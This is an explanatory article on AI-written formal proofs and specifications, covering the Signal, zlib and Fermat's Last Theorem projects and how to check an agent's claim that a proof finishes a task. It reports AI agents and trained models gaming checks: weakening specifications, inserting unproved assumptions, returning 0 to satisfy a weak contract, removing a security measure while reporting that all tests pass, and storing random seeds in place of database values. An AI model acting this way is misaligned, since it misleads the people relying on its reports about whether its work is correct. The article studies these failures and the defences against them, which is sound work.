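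OpenNET describes a case that went further, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, agrees with the format's published standard. People had already specified in that standard how the code should behave.

#### Signal

Google DeepMind chose a more ambitious property for the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that DeepMind's agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. A proof at that level is less likely to have an omission like the one behind KRACK, although it can still leave out something else.

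Schock (2026) explains in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what to prove. The agents took four weeks to prove it, and people had to review only about 1 per cent of the code. Reported lengths of the proof range from over three million lines, in DeepMind's own summary, to about 6.5 million.

DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is evidence that the specification is strong, because a weak one might not have distinguished the broken versions from the repaired one.

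The proof does not cover the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the verified code as a test program for one-to-one messaging, built from part of libsignal, Signal's code library. Someone who reads that "Signal has been verified" might reasonably think the proof also covers group chats.

### When the theorem is already agreed

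Mathematicians usually know what they want to prove long before anyone can prove it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained this statement, so when Anthropic produced a Lean proof in 2026, it could compare its theorem with a version other people had written.

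Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but it relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics that nobody had put into Lean. Claude's first attempts to write the proof in Lean failed. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that records which theorems depend on which others, so agents can see what to prove next.

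DAPLab (2026), the Columbia research group involved, reports that the successful run took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic then rechecked all 29,511 theorems that the proof uses. Agents could misstate these intermediate theorems without endangering the result, because a false statement would have no proof and a useless one would only waste time. People needed to judge only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

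Some agreed theorems take much longer to state than others. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions, some of them enormous. Anyone relying on a computer-checked proof of it would have to confirm that each entry is defined correctly, which is more like reading a software specification than a short theorem.

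### Which barrier has fallen

Proofs have become much easier to produce. UCLA's researchers, who had nearly completed their specification, would probably finish the proofs today. But the best model still failed on more than half of the TLA+ properties it tried to prove, and proofs can take a lot of computation. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem generated about 6 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce.

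Verified software also becomes easier to change when proofs take less work. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 took about a person-year of new proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean. That is a different kind of change from adding a feature, but it suggests that rewriting a large proof no longer has to be a major project. This weakens De Millo and colleagues' objection that real specifications change too often for verification to keep up.

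Specification is still difficult. In each of these projects, people wrote the important statement or had already written something close to it, as a test, a standard or a famous conjecture. Microsoft divides the work in the same way for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. People review the formal versions of the standards and the main properties, while agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties, according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*.

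Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and to choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a verification company, which benefits when people need help with those tasks, but the projects of 2026 support their conclusion. Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, makes the point more simply in *What TLA+ can and can't check*: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

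A team trying to specify a benefits system would therefore gain much less from these advances than UCLA's team would have. An agent could help the team draft rules, find contradictions between them and prove that a program follows them, but it could not settle what the rules should be when the people responsible disagree or haven't decided. Kan and colleagues suggest using a loop like Aria's to generate specifications as well. Aria's loop works because a proof checker rejects every bad proof, but no equivalent program rejects every specification people would not want.

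## Judging an AI's claim that a proof finishes the task

Suppose an AI agent reports that it has written a program and that a proof checker has accepted the proof. Whoever set the task still has to check whether the specification captures what they wanted, whether the agent altered it or assumed part of the answer, whether a useless program would also pass, and whether the proof checker is sound. It is best to check these in that order, because running the proof through more checkers is of little use if the specification is wrong.

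### Does the specification capture what was wanted?

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one of the 2s, or [1, 3, 4], which drops both. Only the person who asked knows which is right. Lahiri compares several ways of writing the answer down:

| Form | For someone who wants [1, 3, 4] | How a computer checks it | Inputs covered |
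|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The result for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] is [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on that list | One |
| Code contract | A number is in the result exactly when it occurs once in the input | Evaluates the rule whenever the program runs | Those that come up |
| Logical contract | The same rule, stated for every possible list | Proves it | All |

A specification written in a more powerful form can still be wrong. Lahiri's rule in the table allows the result [4, 4, 3, 1] because it neither forbids repeats nor fixes the order. A function for removing duplicates could therefore be proved to satisfy the rule for every possible list and still return duplicates. The test in the first row rules out that result, so examples are a good way to check a specification as well as a program.

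#### Testing specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses examples in this way to measure how well AI agents write specifications. It gives agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, to specify in Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. For each problem, the agent writes one condition that defines the valid inputs and another that defines the correct outputs for a given input, but it does not write the program.

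A Verus specification is a logical statement meant for a prover, so it can't normally be run. The researchers extended a Verus feature that turns such statements into ordinary Rust functions returning true or false. For example, "for every position from 0 to *n*" can become a loop. Their evaluator first uses the prover to check whether the specification allows a given example. If the prover can't determine this, the evaluator runs the Rust version.

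Each problem has four kinds of example. The researchers illustrate them with a simpler task, which is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if the number is missing:

| Kind of example | Example | A faulty specification that it exposes | What the fault would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Find 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Requires each number to be larger than the last | The proof would not cover lists with repeats |
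| Invalid input | Find 2 in [3, 2, 3] | Does not require a sorted list | A correct program might be impossible to prove |
| Right output | Find 24 in the first list: −1 | Does not allow −1 | A correct program would fail |
| Wrong output | Find 20 in the first list: 3 | Allows any position that holds 20 | A wrong program would pass |

The wrong outputs and invalid inputs came mainly from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces competitors devise to break each other's programs. These mistakes are more realistic than ones a researcher would invent, because somebody's program actually made them.

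A specification had to give the right verdict on every example, and problems had more than 200 examples on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models managed 21.5 to 25.5 per cent. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent if the examples had not included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. So for about a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted everything it should have but also accepted something it should have rejected. Anyone who checks a specification only against correct examples will miss such faults.

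The researchers found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems it had specified wrongly, so understanding the problem was often not the difficulty. The model was also an unreliable judge of its own work. When shown 191 of its faulty specifications, it judged 49 to be correct.

Newer systems do better on small problems. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) had AI agents specify 187 competition-style tasks in Lean, and 180 of the specifications were provably equivalent to ones people had written. The tasks come from a published benchmark, so the models may have seen some of the answers. The tasks are also about as easy to specify as any, because each is a single function with a clear statement of what to compute.

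#### Specifications of whole designs

Results for TLA+ are much worse. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models the English comments from published TLA+ specifications and asked them to reconstruct the specifications. With the best prompts for each measure, 26.6 per cent of the open-weight models' attempts were valid TLA+ and 8.6 per cent passed the model checker. Most of the models were small or old even then, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

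In a follow-up study, *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were reproducing specifications from their training data. They gave the variables and properties in 111 tasks random new names, which should not affect a model that understands the design. Opus 4.8's score fell from 28.3 to 18.2 per cent, which looks like strong evidence of memorisation.

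Most of the fall came from the marking. The model checker looked for properties under exact names, and in 78 of the tasks the description did not give all of those names. A model can guess that a basic sanity check is called `TypeOK`, because TLA+ users usually call it that, but it could not guess a name like `Octvcq`. The researchers then marked the answers by behaviour on the 90 tasks where this was possible, checking whether the model's specification and the original allowed exactly the same behaviour. With this marking, the score fell only from 38.4 to 35.3 per cent, which could be chance.

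The old marking was also too lenient because the model checker used the model's own definitions of the properties, so an answer that defined `TypeOK` as "true" passed that part of the test. Whoever accepts the work should therefore keep the properties in a file that the agent does not write.

Memorisation can still mislead a customer in a way that renaming doesn't test. In a case Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd's implementation of the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the specification printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. The leading models' specifications in that test scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on agreement with the real program.

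#### What a person has to do

As Lahiri points out, only the user can settle whether a specification is right. RATP's staff checked theirs for Line 14 by reading and testing it, and no tool has removed the need for such checks. But tools can make better use of the user's time. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, writes several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say whether a given output is correct. If someone requests "the shared elements from two lists", the question might be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In one study, 15 developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that a few well-chosen questions help more than a general request to review the specification.

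### Did the agent change the statement or assume the answer?

Once a person has approved the specification, they should save a copy, because an agent that edits the specification can make almost anything pass. It could weaken what the program must deliver or exclude difficult inputs. It could also leave the specification alone and insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. In Dafny, for example, the line `assume false` makes everything after it provable, since anything follows from a false statement.

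Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, had to deal with this while training models to write proved programs. During training, a model receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat. They therefore run two checks on every submission:

- **Specification check.** The system extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. They must match exactly.
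- **Proof check.** The system searches for anything that tells the verifier to accept a statement without proving it, such as an assumption, an axiom or an instruction to skip part of the program. It allows only those that the author of the task put there.

Requiring an exact match rules out some harmless changes to a specification, but it means a computer can do the check by confirming that the two specifications are identical. Deciding which changes are harmless would take judgement.

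An incomplete proof that doesn't cheat scores between 0 and 1, depending on how many of the proof obligations it meets, and a complete one scores between 2 and 3. A program that passes the verifier with an altered specification scores between −1 and 0. One that assumes what it should have proved scores at most −2, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing. An early model fails at nearly every full proof, so without these penalties, cheating would be the easiest way to improve its score. The system also fixes the list of obligations before the model starts. Otherwise a model could add the loop invariant "true", prove it, and get credit.

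With this scoring, the share of unseen DafnyBench problems for which a model could write both the program and the proof rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. When training rewarded only complete success, the share reached 71.0 per cent. The checks therefore did not stop models from learning to write programs and prove them correct.

Someone accepting a Lean proof can run equivalent checks with existing tools. Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the proof checker has accepted it, but the ticks appear even if the theorem relies on a lemma with a "sorry" in place of a proof. A separate command lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that are harmless. If the theorem or anything it depends on contains a "sorry", the list includes an additional axiom.

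Lean's guide treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a stricter tool, comparator. The customer writes a file containing the theorem without its proof. The agent returns a file with the proof, and comparator confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both files. Otherwise, an agent could leave the theorem's wording unchanged but redefine a term in it. Comparator also builds the agent's file in a sandbox, so code in the file can't interfere with the check. Kan and colleagues' rules for Aria, which banned placeholders and changes to lemmas, served the same purpose within a single project.

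### Could a useless program pass?

An agent can leave the specification exactly as it was and still exploit it. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small model to write Dafny programs, using the verifier's verdict as the reward. The average reward on tasks kept out of training rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent of the maximum. Tan then read the model's answers to five sample tasks. One of them, about packing cowbells into boxes, asked in English for a particular number, but its contract required only this:

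result ≥ 0

The model returned 0 and got full marks. Another task asked for the area of a farm left after part of it was taken away. The task's contract already contained a function that computed the answer, so the model just called that function.

Tan classes both copying the answer from the question and returning 0 for the cowbells as specification hacking. Copying is a problem for someone training a model, but someone who needs the area of a farm can accept it as long as the function is right. Returning 0 for the cowbells is useless to everyone.

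The reward of 58.1 per cent clearly overstates what the model had learned, though five tasks are too few to tell by how much. Tan had another model rate a wider set of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 that were not too easy and whose contracts seemed faithful and did not give away too much. On these, the reward never rose above 24.7 per cent. Cheating does not explain the whole drop, since the filter also removed easy tasks that the model could have solved honestly.

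A shop's discount function shows how to repair such a contract. The function takes a price in whole pence and should return the price with 10 per cent off, rounded down. A programmer in a hurry might write:

0 ≤ result ≤ price

That sounds sensible, since a discount should not raise the price or make it negative. But a function that always returns 0 satisfies it, and the shop would give away its stock. The repaired contract is:

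10 × result ≤ 9 × price < 10 × (result + 1)

For a price of 250, the middle term is 2,250, so the result must be 225. Returning 0 now fails, because 2,250 is not less than 10. For each price, the contract allows only the one correct result.

A reviewer can find such faults by checking whether the verifier accepts useless programs, such as one that returns a constant, its input unchanged or an empty list. People do not reliably spot these cases by reading. Lahiri cites a Dafny contract for finding the elements that two lists have in common, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. The repair was to require that an element is in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. An automatic test found the fault by replacing the correct outputs in a set of examples with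 wrong ones and checking whether the contract rejected them.

A condition that no input can meet has the same effect as a weak contract. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system's translation declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. The remedy is to ask for an input that meets all the conditions, which a computer can confirm.

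#### Tasks that no honest program can pass

The opposite fault is a task whose tests contradict its description. An agent can then pass only by violating the description or tampering with the tests. In an example from Biyani and Dvijotham, the task required an agent to preserve a security measure that changes a user's session identifier, but someone had altered a test to conflict with this requirement. The agent removed the measure and reported that all tests passed.

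SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before an agent starts work. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean without judging them. A third connects the two, and Lean then checks whether a program that follows the specification would have to fail a test. If so, the result is a proof that anyone can recheck.

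The researchers tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, after altering the tests to contradict the task descriptions. SpecGuard, using GPT-5.6 Sol, proved a conflict in 51.1 per cent of them. The highest detection rate for any model was 72.8 per cent, including conflicts it found but could not prove.

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly cleared only 8.1 per cent of the broken tasks, compared with 39.8 per cent when they simply asked the model to judge. This does not mean that SpecGuard found more conflicts:

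| Verdict on a broken task | SpecGuard | Model asked to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| No conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |

SpecGuard's advantage is that it usually returned "inconclusive" where the judge gave a confident wrong answer. A person can review the inconclusive cases, but there will be many. Holding back everything SpecGuard did not clear would catch about 92 per cent of the broken tasks but also delay roughly a quarter of the sound ones.

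The proofs also depend on the accuracy of the translations. In a manual audit of 60 proved conflicts, the researchers judged 52 of the formal versions faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Of the 99 wrong verdicts they traced to their causes, none came from Lean's proof checking and 69 per cent came from connecting the specification to the tests. On 22 real conflicts from public software projects, SpecGuard found nine, reported no conflict in one and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

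### Can the proof checker be trusted?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and multiplied by three and increased by one when odd. Kumar's proof was wrong, even though it contained no "sorry" and Lean's proof checker accepted it.

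de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. (De Moura created Lean, whose developers call a proof checker a kernel.) Lean users can define new types of data, and a definition can have parameters. In certain nested definitions, the proof checker dropped any parameter that the data did not use, and so never checked that it made sense. By putting nonsense there, one could prove that false is true, and from that anything follows.

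Nobody would have done this by accident, because Lean's front end, which processes what users type, rejects the nonsensical definition. An attacker has to send it straight to the proof checker. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short example and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later.

The proof had also passed an independent proof checker called nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug made it accept a piece of nonsense in the proof. That bug had been fixed about a week before Lean's bug was reported, but Kumar's proof had been checked with the older version. Kumar thinks the proof exploited nanoda's bug by coincidence, though the AI might have seen the report of it.

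In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the whole idea of independent checking. Paulson, who works on the rival system Isabelle, knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a false proof that the first one let through. Two days later, de Moura reported several. A security-focused AI system at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's proof checker, and nanoda caught every one. These cases show that the two programs mostly make different mistakes, which is the reason for using both, but they came from a deliberate search and so don't show how often a second checker helps in ordinary use. Users need to keep both programs up to date.

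Lean has since made this easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that rechecks a project with the official proof checker and four others. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche that would let it accept a false theorem. A bug in the compiler used to build con-leche could still make it accept one, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in Rust, which depends on a different compiler. The official checker verified con-leche's consistency proof, which is somewhat circular, but a bug would have to affect both checkers in a compatible way to do harm.

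Rechecking very large proofs is still a practical problem. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and acknowledges that the present method does not scale to that size.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. So far, then, agents have been much more likely to exploit a weak specification than a faulty proof checker. An agent under pressure to finish might still stumble on such a bug, and running several proof checkers takes little effort for a project of ordinary size.

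### Four questions about AI-written mathematics

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for mathematicians. It followed OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* restates the four questions, which are roughly:

1. Does the Lean statement match the claim made in words?
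2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second proof checker agree?

Only the first question needs a mathematician. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary of the paper instead. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a paper and a Lean proof side by side could easily assume that the proof confirmed the paper.

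The Xena Project also gives an example of a statement that looks right but is wrong. In a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that weakens a theorem is more dangerous, because the proof will still succeed. This is why mathematics is often easier to judge than software. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the hardest ones. It considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A garbled list of groups would probably make the theorem false,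 and then the proof would have failed. But code that returns the wrong number can still be proved to meet a contract that requires only "result ≥ 0".

Even compiling the code can be difficult. When the Xena Project's author tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author also ran the code in a sandbox, because Lean code can do anything other programs can, including delete files.

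Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, asked the four questions about 26 of its own Lean files. Six proof checkers accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean. For eight theorems in the other files, the list of axioms had gained an entry because Lean's own library had changed, even though nobody had edited the files. The new entry was harmless because it was one of the three standard axioms. It is therefore better to compare the list with the axioms one is willing to allow than with an earlier printout. The most common problem, found in thirteen statements on the site, was wording that claimed more than the files proved.

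### Checking a program that sorts a list

Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, with a proof. The agent proposes this specification:

output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*

In words, the output is ordered. An empty list is ordered too, so a program that throws the input away will pass. The obvious repair is to require that the output has the same elements as the input, but this could mean two things. It could mean that every number in one list also occurs somewhere in the other, or that every number occurs equally often in both. The difference shows up on the input [2, 1, 2]:

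| Output | Ordered | Ordered, and the same numbers occur | Ordered, and each number occurs equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| [1, 2] | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| [1, 1, 2] | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| [2, 1, 2] | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| [1, 2, 2] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A computer can fill in a table like this once somebody has written the outputs in the first column. A person has to choose those outputs, which requires thinking of a list with a repeated number, knowing that the output should keep the repeat, and confirming that the smallest number should come first. The last version of the specification permits exactly one output for each input.

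The customer now saves that version of the specification where the agent can't edit it. Suppose the agent adds a condition that the input is already sorted, and submits a program that returns its input unchanged. The proof is valid, but the customer can find the added condition by comparing the specification with the saved copy, without understanding sorting. The customer can also search for unproved assumptions mechanically, as long as they have decided which axioms to allow.

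Next, the customer writes a program that returns an empty list and another that returns its input, and runs the verifier on each. Both should fail, the first on any list that isn't empty and the second on [2, 1]. The verifier checks the programs, but a person has to come up with them. An AI system could suggest more, and a bad suggestion would only waste a little time.

Finally, a script checks the proof, so no one needs to read it. The script rebuilds the proof in a sandbox, confirms that the tools reject a false theorem, and runs a second proof checker.

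The specification still leaves out speed. A program that tried every arrangement of the list until it found an ordered one would satisfy it, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion arrangements. If the customer wants to sort records by date instead of sorting plain numbers, the specification would have to cover whole records, and it could permit two records with the same date to appear in either order. The customer must therefore also say what should happen to such records. An agent should raise both points, but the customer has to decide them.

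## Which AI tasks can be given a checkable end

The features that made AWS's designs, Line 14 and seL4 specifiable can also serve as questions about a job that someone wants to give to an AI agent. It is best to ask them before the work starts, while changing the job is still cheap. Here are rough answers for five jobs:

| Question | Compression library | Faster cryptographic routine | New access rules | Faster database | Literature review |
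|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody settle exactly what counts as wrong? | Yes | Yes | Yes, given a written policy | For data, but only partly for speed | Only for references and quotations |
| Is one bad case enough to reject the work? | Yes | Yes | Yes | For data, but not for speed | Only for references and quotations |
| Does a reference already exist? | A published format | A mathematical definition | The old rules | The old database | No |
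| Does everything that matters happen inside the computer? | Nearly | No: attackers can time it | No: the rules refer to people | Nearly: disks can fail | No |
| Is the specification much shorter than the work? | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes | No |
| Is there a safe response to doubt? | Report an error | Keep the old routine | Refuse the request | Keep the old database | Admit the doubt |

Whether a reference exists matters more for agents than it did for the industrial projects. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) points out that a working program already contains many unwritten decisions about unusual cases. An agent asked to improve the program can treat its behaviour as the specification, but an agent starting from nothing has to guess how to handle those cases. Software can sometimes write the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads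 Rocq source code and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. A specification taken from an existing program also includes that program's bugs.

### A compression library

lean-zip is a version of zlib, the widely used compression library, written in Lean with AI agents. Its main theorem, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, shows in full, amounts to this:

decompress(compress(*d*, *level*)) = *d*, for every *d* smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level

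The theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing a file below that size never produces a different file. But it would also hold for a library whose compression step left every file unchanged, or one that used a private format no other program could read. A customer should therefore also require the output to follow the published format, which requires a formal definition of that format. Senjak (2018) wrote one in Rocq (then called Coq) because the standard was hard to read. Nothing more authoritative existed to prove the definition against, so Senjak tested it on a standard collection of files.

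The specification cannot require every output to be smaller than its input, because no lossless compressor can do that. There are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two files would have to share an output, and the decompressor could not tell them apart. The specification can instead limit how much a file may grow. The theorem does not cover how well the library compresses ordinary files or how fast it runs, so these have to be measured. ImperialViolet (2026) compares four compression tools on both.

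The theorem also doesn't cover files from elsewhere, such as a malicious archive. In an experiment on the blog kirancodes.me, Claude spent a night attacking lean-zip with 16 fuzzers. The experimenter had first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports two bugs in 105 million executions, both outside the verified code. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, the more serious one was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

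The agents then made the library faster by repeatedly changing the code, and they could keep a change only if the proof still worked (Lorica, 2026, *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*). In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, although it used more memory and other libraries were faster still. The proof allowed the agents to try changes that would otherwise have needed careful human review, and it did not slow the work down.

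### A cryptographic routine

Much cryptography relies on arithmetic with very large numbers, and programmers go to great lengths to speed it up. A draft specification for a fast addition routine is short:

fast(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*) mod 2²⁵⁶, for all 256-bit numbers *a* and *b*

A machine-level specification also has to describe where the numbers are stored. In an example from zkSecurity, the specification requires the routine to replace *b* in memory with *a* + *b*, move a pointer by 32 bytes, and leave particular values in the registers it used.

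Krentsel and colleagues use an 8-bit adder as their example of a task that can be specified completely. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can try them all. A 256-bit adder has 2⁵¹² pairs, and a bug may appear only on rare ones. A fast routine for 256-bit addition splits each number into four 64-bit digits and carries from one to the next, as people do on paper. In decimal, 4 + 5 makes 9 and needs no carry, unless a carry arrives from the right and turns the 9 into 10. If the routine omits this second kind of carry, it fails on about one random input in 2⁶⁵ for a given digit. A billion random tests a second for a century would probably miss the bug, but an attempt to prove the routine correct would fail immediately.

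A routine can satisfy the equation and still leak a secret key through its timing. To prevent this, the specification needs a second clause requiring that the instructions the routine executes and the memory addresses it uses do not depend on secret values. Even then, an attacker with the right equipment may learn something from the chip's power consumption. The rest of the program can also misuse a correct routine, as KRACK showed.

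### Access rules under a stated policy

Suppose a company wants its contractors to be able to read design documents, and written policy says that only the finance team may read payroll files. An agent has to change the rules that the company's software consults. Let old(*r*) and new(*r*) be the answers to a request *r* before and after the change:

1. new(*r*) = allow, if *r* is a contractor's request to read a design document
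2. new(*r*) = old(*r*), for every other request
3. new(*r*) = refuse, if *r* is a request to read a payroll file from anyone outside finance

Rules that refuse everything would break the first clause, and rules that allow everything would break the third. The second clause stops the agent from changing other rules. If a document is marked as both design and payroll, no set of rules can satisfy all three clauses, and the prover can produce that document as a counterexample. Someone at the company then has to decide which clause takes priority.

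AWS designed Cedar for rules of this kind. But a proof about the rules assumes that the facts they refer to are correct. A contractor who left last month may still be on the list, and a payroll file may have the wrong label. The policy itself may also be unclear. Krentsel and colleagues give the example "Prioritize VIP traffic", which a company's networking and billing teams could understand differently.

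### The database that stopped storing data

Liu, Krentsel and colleagues built Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write a whole database for one customer's needs (*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, 2026). The databases are key-value stores, which save a value under a key and return it on request. The customer describes the job on three cards, covering the hardware, the expected workload and the required properties. The agents then repeatedly redesign the program, test it and measure its speed.

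In one early run, about twelve rounds passed without progress, and then the speed jumped roughly sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed, so the agent had stored only the 16-byte seed and recalculated the value whenever a test read it, and the code passed every test.

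The example cards in the paper describe 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory budget of 8 GB. The seeds would take up only 4 GB, so the program would never have to wait for a disk.

The missing clause was that the database must preserve whatever values its clients supply. Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, admit that they never thought of writing this down. A draft might read:

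For every key *k* and every value *v* that a client may send, once the database has confirmed writing *v* under *k*, reading *k* returns *v* until somebody overwrites or deletes it, even after a restart.

The clause covers every value, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values of 100 bytes but only 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, so no method of recalculating values from seeds could satisfy it. The original card did specify that a read should return the last value written, but the tests checked this only for values that the program could predict. Krentsel and colleagues therefore count two omissions, one in the requirements and one in the model of the outside world. They warn that a proof based on the assumption that clients send only the benchmark's values would not have helped.

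To remedy this, Liu and colleagues put hidden randomness in the test values, restarted the database during tests, and had another agent regularly inspect the code for tricks. The finished databases beat the best existing one on all 18 sets of cards, by up to 4.6 times.

Their other examples show that whether a trick counts as cheating can depend on the specification. One program used each key directly as a position in a table, which was very fast because the keys in that test happened to be consecutive whole numbers. With most real keys, it would have returned wrong data. But if a customer's keys really are consecutive, the customer can state that on the workload card, and the same trick is then good engineering.

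Even a complete proof that a program handles data correctly does not establish its speed, which has to be measured. *The engine knew the row numbers* (Foma, 2026) describes database engines that agents wrote and formally verified, with reported speeds at least 22 times those of leading systems. Thomas Neumann, who built one of the slower systems, found that part of the gain came from how the benchmark numbers its rows. The code gave correct answers on any database, but its speed would be much less impressive on most of them. A customer should therefore measure speed on a workload the agent has never seen.

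### A literature review

Part of a literature review can have a specification too:

- Every reference matches a real publication in a named catalogue.
- Every quotation appears word for word in the work it cites.
- Every paper returned by an agreed search is either discussed or listed with a reason for leaving it out.

These checks would catch invented references, which are a real problem with AI writing, and papers that the agent ignored without saying so. But they would accept a review that dismissed every paper as "outside the scope", or one that quoted "the treatment works" from a sentence that began "We found no evidence that". Somebody who knows the subject has to judge whether the review is fair, whether the search used the right terms, and whether the argument is worth reading. The specification covers most of the job for the compression library, but less than half of it for the review.

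### What agents deliver when only part of the request is checked

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found in *Building to the Test* that an agent that has to pass a check on one part of a job often does the rest less well. They asked two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table, a web-page component that displays rows and lets users sort and select them. The original was written for the web framework React, and the agents had to produce a reusable library for another framework, Angular.

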